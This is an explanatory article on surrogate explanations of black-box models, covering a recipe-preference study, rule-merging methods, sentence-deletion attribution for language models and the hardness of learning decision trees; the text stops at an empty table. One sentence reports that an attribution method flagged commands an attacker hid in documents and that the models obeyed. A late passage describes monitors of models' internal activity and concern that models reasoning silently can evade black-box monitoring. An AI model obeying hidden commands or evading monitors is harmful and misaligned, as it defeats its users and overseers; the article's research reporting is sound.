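For a network trained on circles of points, decision trees without a depth limit stayed faithful at every radius and also became simpler as the ball shrank. On a diabetes data set, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted the surrogates with Lasso. Smaller balls generally gave higher fidelity and, under strong penalties, fewer non-zero weights.

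These trends come from a few examples, mostly with two features, and needn't hold everywhere. As the region shrinks, the lowest worst-case error achievable by a surrogate of a given size never rises, but the lowest average error can. Suppose a network approves every loan except in one corner of the input space, where it computes the exclusive-or of two features, and 4 percent of applicants fall in that corner, spread evenly over the four combinations. A tree with a single leaf matches the network on 98 percent of applications. For a query in the corner, no tree with one or two leaves matches more than half of the neighbouring cases.

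### The recipe study

Fossemò and colleagues measured global and local surrogates of the same black boxes. They surveyed 54 people about 100 popular recipes from an Italian cookery website. Each person ranked 21 recipes in three overlapping lists of ten, which gave 210 labelled pairs of recipes per person. The researchers labelled a pair "uncertain" when the person's lists contradicted each other about it.

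The researchers trained a separate network for each person on 157 of the pairs. On average, the networks correctly predicted 83 percent of the other 53. They then explained only the ten most accurate networks, so the results may not extend to people whose tastes are harder to predict.

Each surrogate is a list of up to five rules. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, finds them. Most rules reward or penalise one feature of a recipe. Each rule has a priority, and lower-priority rules matter only if the higher-priority ones leave a tie. A typical global surrogate rewards vegetables, meat and difficulty, and penalises stewing, as well as dairy in first courses.

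For the global surrogates, ILASP learned from 45, 105 or 190 random pairs, and the researchers tested the rules on 105 others. Fidelity ranged from 65 to 74 percent, depending on the number of pairs and how the researchers reduced the number of features. More pairs didn't reliably improve fidelity. With all the features, it was 67 percent with 45 pairs, 72 percent with 105 and 65 percent with 190. The researchers found that the set of 190 happened to resemble the networks' training data less than the set of 105.

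For the local surrogates, the researchers drew 100 pairs of recipes per person as queries. They made altered copies of each query by adding Gaussian noise to the features of both recipes. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, controls how local the explanation is. ILASP fitted rules to the network's answers on the copies, and the researchers then checked whether the rules gave the same answer as the network on the original query.

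The table shows the results with 105 copies per query. The first row gives results for the global surrogate, fitted to 105 pairs with the same feature-selection method.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Rules | Agreement with stated tastes | Seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 73.7% | 4.9 | 61.0% | 971 |
| Local, σ = 1 | 65.8% | 2.57 | 62.0% | 960 |
| Local, σ = 0.1 | 86.1% | 1.43 | 64.1% | 192 |
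| Local, σ = 0.01 | 96.8% | 1.06 | 58.8% | 4.5 |
| Local, σ = 0.001 | 98.1% | 1.00 | 58.1% | 3.9 |

With the widest noise, the local rules matched the network less often than the single global surrogate did, although there were only about half as many of them. Narrower noise made the local rules more faithful, fewer and faster to find.

The times in the table are for one query, whereas a global surrogate, once built, answers every query. Local explanations take longer in total from the sixth query on at σ = 0.1, and from about the 250th at σ = 0.001. They take much longer with larger training sets. With 190 copies and σ = 0.1, each query took 402 seconds, so explaining 105 pairs would take almost twelve hours, compared with less than two for the global surrogate. With 190 copies and σ = 0.001, the time per query jumped to 1,102 seconds, which the researchers could not explain and treated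 as an outlier.

The column on stated tastes compares the rules with people's survey ratings of ingredients and preparation methods, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers kept the features that appear in a surrogate, replaced its weights and priorities with ones derived from these ratings, and counted how often the two versions gave the same answer. Agreement was highest at σ = 0.1 and fell below its starting point at the two smallest values of σ. Fossemò and colleagues suggest that very small neighbourhoods lead to overfitting.

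The 58 percent agreement at σ = 0.001 is even less impressive than it looks, because ties can inflate it. Suppose a surrogate has one rule, which rewards or penalises one feature. If the person's rating of that feature points in the same direction, the two versions always agree. If it points in the opposite direction, they agree only when the recipes tie on that feature. The rule's direction therefore matched the person's taste at most 58 percent of the time, which is little better than chance.

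Such a rule can still be almost perfectly faithful at the query. Suppose the network prefers a recipe with more vegetables, less dairy and a longer cooking time than its rival. With very little noise, practically every noisy copy of the query keeps all three differences. If the network also gives nearly all the copies the same answer, the rules "prefer vegetables", "avoid dairy" and "prefer slow cooking" all fit equally well, so we can't tell from their fidelity which of these features, if any, the network responds to.

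### Did the local rules meet the definition?

Fossemò and colleagues define a local explanation by its error on a ball around the query, but they tested each local surrogate only at the centre of the ball. The 98 percent is the share of queries that the rules got right, so it doesn't measure how far from a query the rules hold. A sounder test would draw new points from the same neighbourhood, measure how often the rules agree with the network on them, and compare that rate with the rate for a constant answer.

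Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the neighbourhood isn't a ball either. If the noise affects fifteen features in each of two recipes, it typically moves the pair a straight-line distance of about 5.5σ, and some copies land further away. The researchers wanted ILASP to prioritise copies close to the query. But in the published formula, the penalty for getting a copy wrong equals its distance from the query, so distant copies count more unless their code reverses this.

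For 5 to 10 percent of queries, ILASP returned no rules, usually because the network was uncertain about nearly all the copies. The researchers excluded these queries because they weren't sure how to test an empty set of rules. Under their definition, though, two recipes with equal scores count as "uncertain", so an empty set gives the answer "uncertain", which would often have been right. If a tenth of the queries at σ = 0.001 had no rules, including them would put fidelity between 88 and 98 percent.

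The remaining surrogates probably handled uncertainty badly. Average recall at σ = 0.001 was 68 percent. If this average weights the three answers equally, it is about what the rules would score if they classified every definite preference correctly and every uncertain case incorrectly.

The limit of five rules can serve as the complexity threshold κ, but the researchers never set the relative tolerance ε or estimated the lowest error that any candidate achieves on the ball, so nobody can tell which of these surrogates meet the researchers' definition of an explanation.

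The study's best evidence that going local helps comes from the results at σ = 0.1, where fidelity was 12 percentage points higher than with the global surrogate and agreement with stated tastes also rose. But fidelity also depended heavily on the choice of features. With the same noise and number of copies, it was 80 percent with all the features, 94 percent with 34 of them and 86 percent with 15. Narrowing the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 made a smaller difference.

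### Building a global explanation from local ones

The five lines for x² make a good global surrogate because each has a stated interval where it applies, and the intervals join without overlapping. Local explanations of real black boxes often overlap, contradict each other or don't state where they hold, so researchers have developed several ways to select or merge them.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced submodular pick, an early method, in the same paper as LIME. It chooses a small set of representative queries and shows the user their explanations. It favours explanations that include features important across the data set, and avoids choosing several that include the same ones. This gives a quick overview of the model, but the explanations are chosen to cover features rather than inputs, so a user with a new case still has to guess which one applies.

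Rules are easier to merge because their conditions state where they apply. In a preliminary experiment, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) give a full procedure in *GLocalX*. They start with one local rule for each record in a data set, then repeatedly find the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar groups of records and try to merge them.

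When rules agree on the outcome, GLocalX loosens them as it merges them. For example, "refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" become "refuse anyone aged 40 or over". When rules conflict, it leaves the more faithful one unchanged and narrows the other to reduce the overlap. It keeps a merge only if the merge doesn't worsen a score that combines fidelity with the length of the rules. When no merge passes this test, it keeps only the most faithful rules, up to a number the user chooses.

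The table compares the result with the full collection of local rules and with a depth-four decision tree fitted directly to the black box's outputs. Each entry gives fidelity on new cases, with the reported number of rules in brackets.

| Task and black box | All local rules | GLocalX | Shallow tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, neural network | 0.880 (6,838) | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) |
| Re-arrest, random forest | 0.658 (1,515) | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) |
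| Tax evasion, random forest | 0.794 (2,013) | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) |
| Credit, random forest | 0.766 (210) | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) |

GLocalX was more faithful than the full collection of local rules in all eight comparisons that Setzu and colleagues ran. A local rule is accurate near its query, but its conditions may also match records far away, where nobody has tested it. Combining 1,515 such rules therefore adds many wrong answers.

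Compared with the shallow tree, GLocalX was more faithful in four of the eight cases and less faithful in the other four, though it always used fewer rules. An analyst who can query the black box freely may do just as well by fitting a small tree directly. The paper doesn't report how often each black box gave its more common answer, so two rules with a fidelity of 0.786 may be no more faithful than always giving that answer.

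A small number of rules doesn't guarantee an efficient explanation. In the paper's example for the re-arrest forest, three of the six rules are special cases of other rules with the same outcome, so these three can change a prediction only where rules with different outcomes overlap.

*CFIRE* (2025) extends rules more cautiously. It finds combinations of features that local explanations often mark as important together, then draws the smallest box around the examples where this happens. *CFIRE* was tested on 50 accurate black boxes per task, because equally good models can behave differently and an explanation method should work for all of them.

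Another approach is to build the regions first. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) queries the black box at points spread evenly over the input space, then splits the space into boxes and fits a linear model in each. It stops splitting a box when its linear model has an R² above 0.95 or when too few points remain. Together, the linear models form a global surrogate, like the five lines for x². Each one is also a local explanation whose box shows exactly where it applies, and looking it up takes no further queries.

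The R² threshold can create unnecessary pieces. On any interval from 0 to h, the curve x² is a scaled copy of the curve from 0 to 1, so the best line has an R² of 0.94 however short the interval is. GLEAMS would keep splitting the leftmost piece until it contained only a few points, long after the error had become negligible. An absolute error tolerance would avoid this.

The number of queries is a more serious limit. Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, doubles the number of points for each additional feature. With only two values per feature, the bank's twenty features would require more than a million combinations.

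In tests, GLEAMS worked well on wine data and badly on data sets with more features. One test compared the ranking of features by weight with their ranking by how much they change the black box's prediction within a box. For neural networks, the average rank correlation on the wine data was 0.77 for GLEAMS and 0.51 for LIME. On house prices, it was −0.19 for GLEAMS and 0.63 for LIME.

*ExplainReduce* selects from existing local models without merging them. It starts with a few hundred, typically 500, and computes the error of each one on every item in the data set. It then chooses k of them, called proxies. In one version, the aim is to maximise coverage, here the share of items for which at least one proxy has an error within a set tolerance. Finding the best set is intractable in general, so the algorithm adds whichever model covers the most new items at each step. This is guaranteed to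 reach at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible coverage, which is 67 percent of it for five proxies. In practice the algorithm came close to the best.

Across twelve data sets and several kinds of local explanation, a few proxies were usually enough. Five could match, and sometimes beat, the average error of all 500 local models on new cases, and adding more proxies helped little. In one example, four proxies summarised a random forest that distinguishes two kinds of particle jet, and their weights were consistent with the physics.

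Coverage alone is a weak test, because it counts an item as covered if any proxy is close, even if a user has no way to know which one. Suppose the black box outputs probabilities and the tolerance is a gap of 0.1. The five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then cover every possible input of every such black box. All the information would lie in the assignment of inputs to constants, which coverage does not measure.

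The error on new cases is a fairer measure, since the method has to choose a proxy without the black box's answer. ExplainReduce finds the most similar item in the training data and uses that item's proxy. On census data about income, a single global linear model had a lower average error on new cases than the full set of local models, although it was within the tolerance for only about 60 percent of the training items. The simple way ExplainReduce assigns proxies may explain this surprising result. The local models included a good explanation for more people, but a new person could easily be given a model that suited someone else.

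## What is a neighbourhood when the black box is a language model?

An analyst can add €1,000 to an applicant's debt and call the result a nearby loan application. It is harder to say which prompts are near each other, because inserting the word "not" may reverse a text's meaning, while a good paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. Inside the model, each word becomes a list of numbers, so someone with access to these lists could add a little noise to them. But hardly any of the resulting lists correspond to a text that a user could type.

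The outputs are also hard to compare. A bank's network returns one probability, but a language model can return any text, and there is no standard way to measure the difference between two texts.

Current methods avoid both problems by deleting parts of the prompt. The analyst divides the prompt into n parts, such as words or sentences, and the neighbourhood is all 2ⁿ versions made by keeping or dropping each part. A version's distance from the original is the number of parts it drops. The analyst then fixes one answer, usually the model's answer to the full prompt, and records its probability under each version. The black box now has n yes-or-no inputs and returns a single number. LIME deleted words in this way in 2016, but for models that classify texts rather than write them.

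### A sparse linear surrogate

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a five-step method that uses deletions to find which sentences of a document led a model to make a particular statement.

1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Make altered copies, dropping each sentence with a probability of 1/2.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would produce the original statement word for word.
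4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suits a linear model better than a probability does.
5. Fit a sparse linear model with Lasso. A sentence's weight estimates how much its presence raises the log-odds of the statement.

In one example, the document had 98 sentences about Antarctica, and two of them accounted for most of the model's statement about the weather. The method needed 32 queries. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but Lasso can if few sentences matter. In theory, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only logarithmically with the length of the document. The method sets no maximum number of non-zero weights, so the strength of the Lasso penalty determines how many remain.

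Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. The average document length ranged from 32 to 166 sentences across the data sets. They measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's actual probabilities on new random deletions. A surrogate with a high rank correlation puts the deletions in roughly the right order, but its predictions could still be far off. With 32 queries, the method matched or beat every alternative they compared it with, including deleting one sentence at a time, which takes a query per sentence. They also measured the RMSE for two data sets and found that Lasso gave accurate surrogates with only a few deletions.

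When the model obeyed a command that an attacker had hidden in the document, the method gave that command the highest weight more than 95 percent of the time, although two of the test sets had only about twenty cases each.

This surrogate is local in that it applies to a single prompt and a single statement, but the altered copies differ greatly from the original. A random copy of the 98-sentence document is missing about 49 sentences, and almost never fewer than 30. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their surrogate global because it covers all deletions and gives no extra weight to small ones.

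### When either sentence is enough

Suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and two sentences in the document each give the year as 1987. The model answers "1987" if the prompt contains at least one of them. Let the output be 1 for that answer and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if the prompt contains the first sentence and 0 if not, and define b in the same way for the second. An additive surrogate has the form c + ua + vb.

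For any additive surrogate, the outputs with both sentences and with neither have the same sum as the two outputs with one sentence each. For the model, the first sum is 1 + 0 = 1 and the second is 1 + 1 = 2. Because these sums differ by 1, the absolute values of the surrogate's four errors must add up to at least 1, so the largest is at least 1/4. The surrogate 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b achieves this minimum and also has the smallest mean squared error.

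| Sentences in the prompt | Model | Best additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The best additive surrogate has an R² of 2/3. Fitting it to log-odds doesn't raise the R², because the model's output still takes only two values. For example, the probability of "1987" might be 95 percent when at least one of the two sentences is present and 5 percent when neither is. The surrogate fitted to log-odds then predicts that deleting one sentence will lower the probability from 99 to 81 percent, but it actually stays at 95 percent.

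The size of the neighbourhood changes the explanation. If the analyst allows only one deletion, the output is always 1, so a surrogate with two zero weights fits perfectly and suggests that neither sentence matters. If she allows two deletions, both sentences get a weight of 0.5. Neither surrogate shows that either sentence alone is enough for an output of 1.

Further repetition makes the fit worse. If k sentences each suffice, the output is 0 with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its variance is 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). Each sentence gets a weight of 2¹⁻ᵏ, and together the weights account for a variance of k/4ᵏ. Dividing gives

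R² = k/(2ᵏ − 1),

which is 0.43 for three sentences and 0.16 for five. With ten, only one version in 1,024 lacks them all, so 32 queries would probably miss it and every weight would be zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble with repeated information, and suggest testing the surrogate on a few deletions held back from the fitting. With ten repetitions, though, that test would probably miss the problem too.

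### Adding interactions

The museum example has an exact surrogate, a + b − ab, whose last term is an interaction between the two sentences. Such terms are hard to find in a long prompt, because a hundred sentences have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, most of which don't matter.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important ones without listing them all. Its surrogate is a sum of parity terms. Each term belongs to a set of parts, and it adds a fixed amount if the prompt contains an even number of those parts and subtracts that amount if the number is odd. For the museum, the constant is 3/4, and the amount is −1/4 each for the first sentence, the second sentence and the pair. Dropping the term for the pair gives the best additive surrogate again.

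SPEX chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals. The pattern of deletions sorts all possible terms into 256 groups. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one large term. Shifting the pattern flips the sign of that term or leaves it unchanged, depending on which parts the term involves, so a series of shifts identifies those parts. SPEX then subtracts the terms it has found and searches again.

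The researchers measured R² on 10,000 random versions of each prompt. The table shows some of the results for film reviews and for HotpotQA and DROP, two sets of questions about supplied texts.

| Data and length | Queries (thousands) | Terms kept | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16–22 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
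| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16–22 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The perfect score in the first row is unsurprising because a 14-word review has only 16,384 versions, and 21,504 queries are enough to try them all. Interactions make a large difference for short HotpotQA prompts, where the model has to combine facts from several sentences. For the longer prompts in the table, they add between 5 and 14 percentage points, and more than half of the variance for DROP remains unexplained.

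LIME's linear form probably limits its score. LIME gives more weight to versions near the original, while the test versions lack about half of their parts, but a linear surrogate without this weighting scored about the same.

SPEX has no preset limit on the number of terms. Its settings assume that few terms matter and that each involves at most about five parts. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when these assumptions don't hold. An explanation with seventy-three terms would also take a person a long time to read, especially when some terms involve several sentences.

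One example directly tests the SPEX explanation. In it, a small language model answers a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The prompt's last sentence adds that pulling it might strain a muscle. The model gave the right answer, not to pull, in only 11.8 percent of 1,000 runs. The last sentence should help, but SPEX gave many of its words negative weights. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, as expected from those weights.

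They also compared SPEX's strongest interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls the method widely applicable but objects that the human annotations are a flat list, while SPEX outputs logical combinations. In the museum example, a list of both sentences would match an explanation that requires both and an explanation that requires either one equally well.

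### Fewer queries

Querying a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by using another regularity, which is that when a set of parts has a large term, the sets with one part fewer usually have large terms too. Among the largest terms for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, on average more than 80 percent of these smaller sets also had large terms.

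ProxySPEX queries the language model on inputs with random parts deleted and fits boosted trees to the results. Boosted trees are hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An exact formula converts the trees into parity terms, and the method keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the fidelity of the full set. The readable surrogate simplifies the trees, which are themselves a surrogate, so its fidelity has to be measured against the language model, not the trees.

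The experiments used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n queries for a prompt with n parts, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 queries for a prompt of 100 sentences. The prompts had 64 to 128 sentences or 256 to 512 words, and the captioned images had 60 to 85 parts. On film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Across the four data sets, its R² was on average about 15 to 25 percent higher than that of a linear surrogate, whose R² stopped improving as the number of queries grew.

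The trees did badly in a simulation where sets of five parts mattered but their smaller subsets did not. The term for each such set is a five-part version of exclusive-or, and greedy tree-growing fails on it just as it does on the two-part version. The museum example suits ProxySPEX much better, because each sentence's own term is as large as the pair's.

### Missing text and fixed answers

Nobody writes film reviews with half the words missing, so R² over random deletions mostly measures how well the surrogate imitates the model on inputs that the model will never receive. Sampling loan applicants uniformly over the range of every feature causes a similar problem. Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text but can still change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco."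 Deleting the second sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John. SPEX replaces each missing part with a placeholder, which shows where text was removed but produces prompts full of placeholders.

An analyst could instead have another language model rewrite each sentence. Each sentence would still have two versions, so the same surrogates would work, but the explanation would measure something different. A paraphrase tests whether the wording matters, while changing a date from 1987 to 1992 tests whether the model follows the document. Deletion tests whether the model needs the document to answer. A model that learned the date in training does not, so a sentence can get a weight of zero under deletion even though it fully supports the answer. Rewriting also makes the neighbourhood depend on how the second model tends to rewrite sentences, which the analyst would have to check.

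Measuring the probability of a fixed answer can also mislead, because a deletion that makes the model say "it opened in 1987" instead of "1987" lowers the probability of the original wording although the answer is the same. Earlier parts of a response can also hide the document's influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the birth date from the document may have no effect on the second sentence when the analyst holds the first fixed. The problem is worse for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because holding the reasoning fixed can hide the document's influence on the answer, and letting it vary requires sampling many chains of reasoning for every deletion.

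### Replacement models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, build another kind of surrogate. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the perceptrons with a more readable substitute made of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They trained the substitute to minimise its error plus a penalty on the number and strength of active features, much as LIME minimises the sum of error and complexity.

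The result, called a replacement model, accepts any prompt, so it is a global surrogate. For an 18-layer model, the largest version had ten million features and predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text could be quite different. Nobody could read ten million features, and Suzuki and Wang's inequality suggests that any completely faithful explanation of a language model's behaviour would also be very long.

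To study a single prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The outputs match the original model's exactly only because of these error terms, just as the constant 1/2 matches x² at x = 0.9 once an error term of 0.31 is added. A better test is to change a feature and see whether the original model responds as the replacement predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that it generally did, with some deviations. The explanation is a graph of how features influence each other and the output. Even after pruning, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

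Replacement models and black-box surrogates both imitate a complicated function with a simpler one, and the fidelity of both depends on the choice of test inputs. But a replacement model must also imitate the original's intermediate steps, so building one requires the original's weights and internal activations. Outsiders can therefore build one only for models whose weights are available. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public software library for finding attribution graphs, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX need only the probability of a given answer, though some commercial services don't reveal it.

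Some researchers now doubt that a second model is necessary. Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable, and that earlier evidence to the contrary came largely from fixable problems with old architectures and tools.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Complete explanations of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. The team also worries that black-box monitoring will become less effective, because newer models can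 do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

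## Can a near-optimal surrogate be found and checked?

A few hundred queries are often enough to measure how well a given surrogate imitates a black box, whether the black box is a bank's small network or a huge language model. Finding the best surrogate under a complexity limit can take far longer, as can proving that a surrogate is within ε of the best.

### Estimating the error

Suppose the bank's analyst has a finished tree and wants to know its disagreement rate D, the share of applications on which the tree and the network differ. She draws n applications independently at random, queries the network on each, and finds that the two differ on a share D̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, gives

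P(|D̂ − D| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/(2t²). For a margin of t = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 queries are enough. A margin of t = 0.01 requires 18,445 queries.

The formula does not depend on the number of features or the size of the black box. But it only covers the average over the distribution the analyst samples from. If newcomers to the country make up 1 percent of applicants, only about seven of the 738 queries will concern them, so an analyst interested in newcomers needs 738 queries about newcomers alone.

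Sampling can't bound the worst-case error by itself. If the tree matches the network on all 738 applications, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 0.41 percent of inputs, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one mismatch. But the tree and the network could still give opposite answers on an input she never tried.

To rule that out, she needs a limit on how quickly the gap between the two models' scores can change, like the Lipschitz limits discussed earlier. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and moving each feature by at most t changes the gap by at most t. She can then find the worst-case error to within 0.05 by querying the centre of every cell in a grid with ten equal cells per feature. This takes 100 queries with two features and ten billion with ten.

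### Choosing and testing with the same queries

The figure of 738 applies if the analyst chose the surrogate before she saw the test queries. Suppose she has 1,000 surrogates, each of which matches the black box on exactly half of all inputs, with independent mistakes. Each has a 0.6 percent chance of getting at least 16 of 20 random queries right, so about six of the 1,000 will do so. If she picks the best and reports its score on those 20 queries, she will report a fidelity of 80 percent or more for a surrogate whose true fidelity is 50 percent.

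She can most easily fix this by testing the chosen surrogate on fresh queries. Alternatively, she can make the first sample large enough to estimate every candidate's error at once. With H candidates, the chance that any of the estimates is off by t or more is at most H times the bound above, so n must be at least ln(40H)/(2t²). The bank's chain of five questions took 82 bits to describe, and fewer than 2⁸³ trees have descriptions that short. With 12,245 queries, she can estimate all their errors to within 0.05. The tree with the lowest error on the sample then has an error on the region within 0.1 of the best tree's. Each extra bit of description length adds about 139 queries.

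LIME can generate new altered copies of an input as needed. Methods such as MAPLE instead reuse the same real examples for every local explanation, so they can overfit. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, Nagarajan and Li (2021) describe a bound on this overfitting from a paper they wrote with two colleagues. The usual measure of error tests a real input's explanation at artificial points nearby. The bound instead uses a measure that picks a query near a real input and tests the query's explanation at the real input, so the black box's odd behaviour on unrealistic inputs affects the result less.

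The bound limits how far the error on unseen inputs can exceed the error on the m examples used for fitting. Its main term is the complexity of a single local model, which shrinks as 1/√m, multiplied by ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. The value of ρ ranges from 1 when all neighbourhoods are identical to √m when none overlap. With no overlap, the growth in ρ cancels the 1/√m decrease, so more data does not improve the bound.

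For neural networks trained on standard regression data sets, Nagarajan and Li found neighbourhoods that kept the fitting error reasonably low while ρ grew roughly as m^0.2. The product then shrinks as m^(−0.3), so halving it takes about ten times as much data, compared with four times if ρ were constant. Wider neighbourhoods brought the errors on fitted and unseen inputs closer together. But with many features, the bounds become too large to be useful.

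### Finding the best tree

*Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (2025) states the standard problem for a finite sample, which is to find a tree with at most s questions that makes at most t errors. If the features are yes-or-no, a program can solve it by brute force. Each node of a tree corresponds to a set of conditions, with each feature marked "yes", "no" or not yet asked. The program finds the best subtree for every such set, starting with the most detailed sets and using the results to build the larger subtrees. With n features there are 3ⁿ sets, which is 3.5 billion for twenty features and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred.

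Computer scientists have good reason to think that no method avoids this kind of growth in every case. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-hard problem that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. In 1976, Hyafil and Rivest proved that building the smallest tree that fits a data set perfectly is NP-hard, for trees whose questions can be more complicated than asking for the value of one feature.

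Fitting a surrogate might have been easier than fitting an ordinary tree, because the analyst can choose her own queries. The hardness proofs for ordinary trees used black boxes that output yes if any of a few secret features is present, along with examples from which those features are hard to identify. With queries, she can find the features by switching on one at a time and seeing which ones produce a yes.

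Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that the problem remains hard in general even with queries. They start from a known NP-hard problem, which we can picture as choosing the fewest towns on a map so that every road has a chosen town at one or both ends. The simplest version of their black box has one yes-or-no input per town. It outputs yes if exactly two inputs are yes and a road joins those two towns.

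A tree that reproduces this black box exactly must output "no" when every town is set to "no". If the path for that input tested neither end of some road, changing both of those towns to "yes" would lead to the same leaf, and the tree would wrongly output "no". The towns on this path therefore touch every road, so the tree can be small only if some small selection of towns touches every road. Anyone can answer queries to the black box by looking at the map, without solving the problem, so queries provide no information beyond what the map already contains.

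The full proof enlarges this black box so that the selected towns account for most of the tree's size, then identifies inputs on which even an approximate tree must be large. The result holds even if the analyst has the whole black box written out as a decision tree and her surrogate may disagree with it on some small fixed share of inputs. If the black box has an exact tree of size s, the lowest possible error is zero. With κ = s and a small enough ε, the theorem then applies exactly to the task of finding an explanation under Fossemò and colleagues' definition.

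Allowing a somewhat larger tree doesn't help either. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to trees within any constant factor of the smallest size.

The preceding results concern trees that grow with the number of features. If the analyst limits the depth to three, a program can try each first question and then optimise the two branches separately. With a hundred yes-or-no features, it has to test about 3.9 million choices for the last question on a path (100 × 2 × 99 × 2 × 98). A program can therefore often find the tree that best fits a given sample when the tree is small enough for a person to read. Numerical features make the search longer because each cut-off counts as a separate question. With 2,000 possible questions, the same search tests about 32 billion choices.

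### Faster methods for simpler inputs

The theorem by Koch and colleagues allows any distribution of inputs. When all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, a 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan uses queries to find a tree of size s in time poly(n) · s^(O(log log s)). This is almost polynomial, since log log s is only about 4.3 for a tree with a million leaves.

Greedy methods also have guarantees for simple distributions. In *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces*, Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) analyse a greedy algorithm that splits on the most influential feature. A feature's influence is the probability that redrawing it at random changes the black box's output. At each step, the algorithm expands the leaf with the largest product of reach (the probability that an input arrives at that leaf) and influence.

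This rule succeeds on exclusive-or, where TREPAN-style greedy searches can get stuck. Redrawing either bit changes the answer half the time, so each bit has influence 1/2, while an irrelevant feature has none. The tree is exact after three splits. The analyst can measure influence by querying pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature, which is hard to do with a fixed data set.

An earlier guarantee for this method covered only uniform inputs. Moakhar and colleagues extend it to any distribution in which the features are independent. If a black box has an exact tree in which every path has D questions, their theorem guarantees that the greedy tree needs at most (e/ε)^(D²) leaves to reach an error of ε. For D = 3 and ε = 0.05, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ leaves, although twenty yes-or-no features have only about a million combinations. The theorem describes how tree size grows, but its bound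 is too loose to be useful for a surrogate with eight leaves.

Real features are also rarely independent, so the guarantee may not carry over to actual loan applications.

### After the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

Some hardness results depended on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which has since been refuted. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps for a list of ordinary length. This refutes ETH because the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

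| Claim | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
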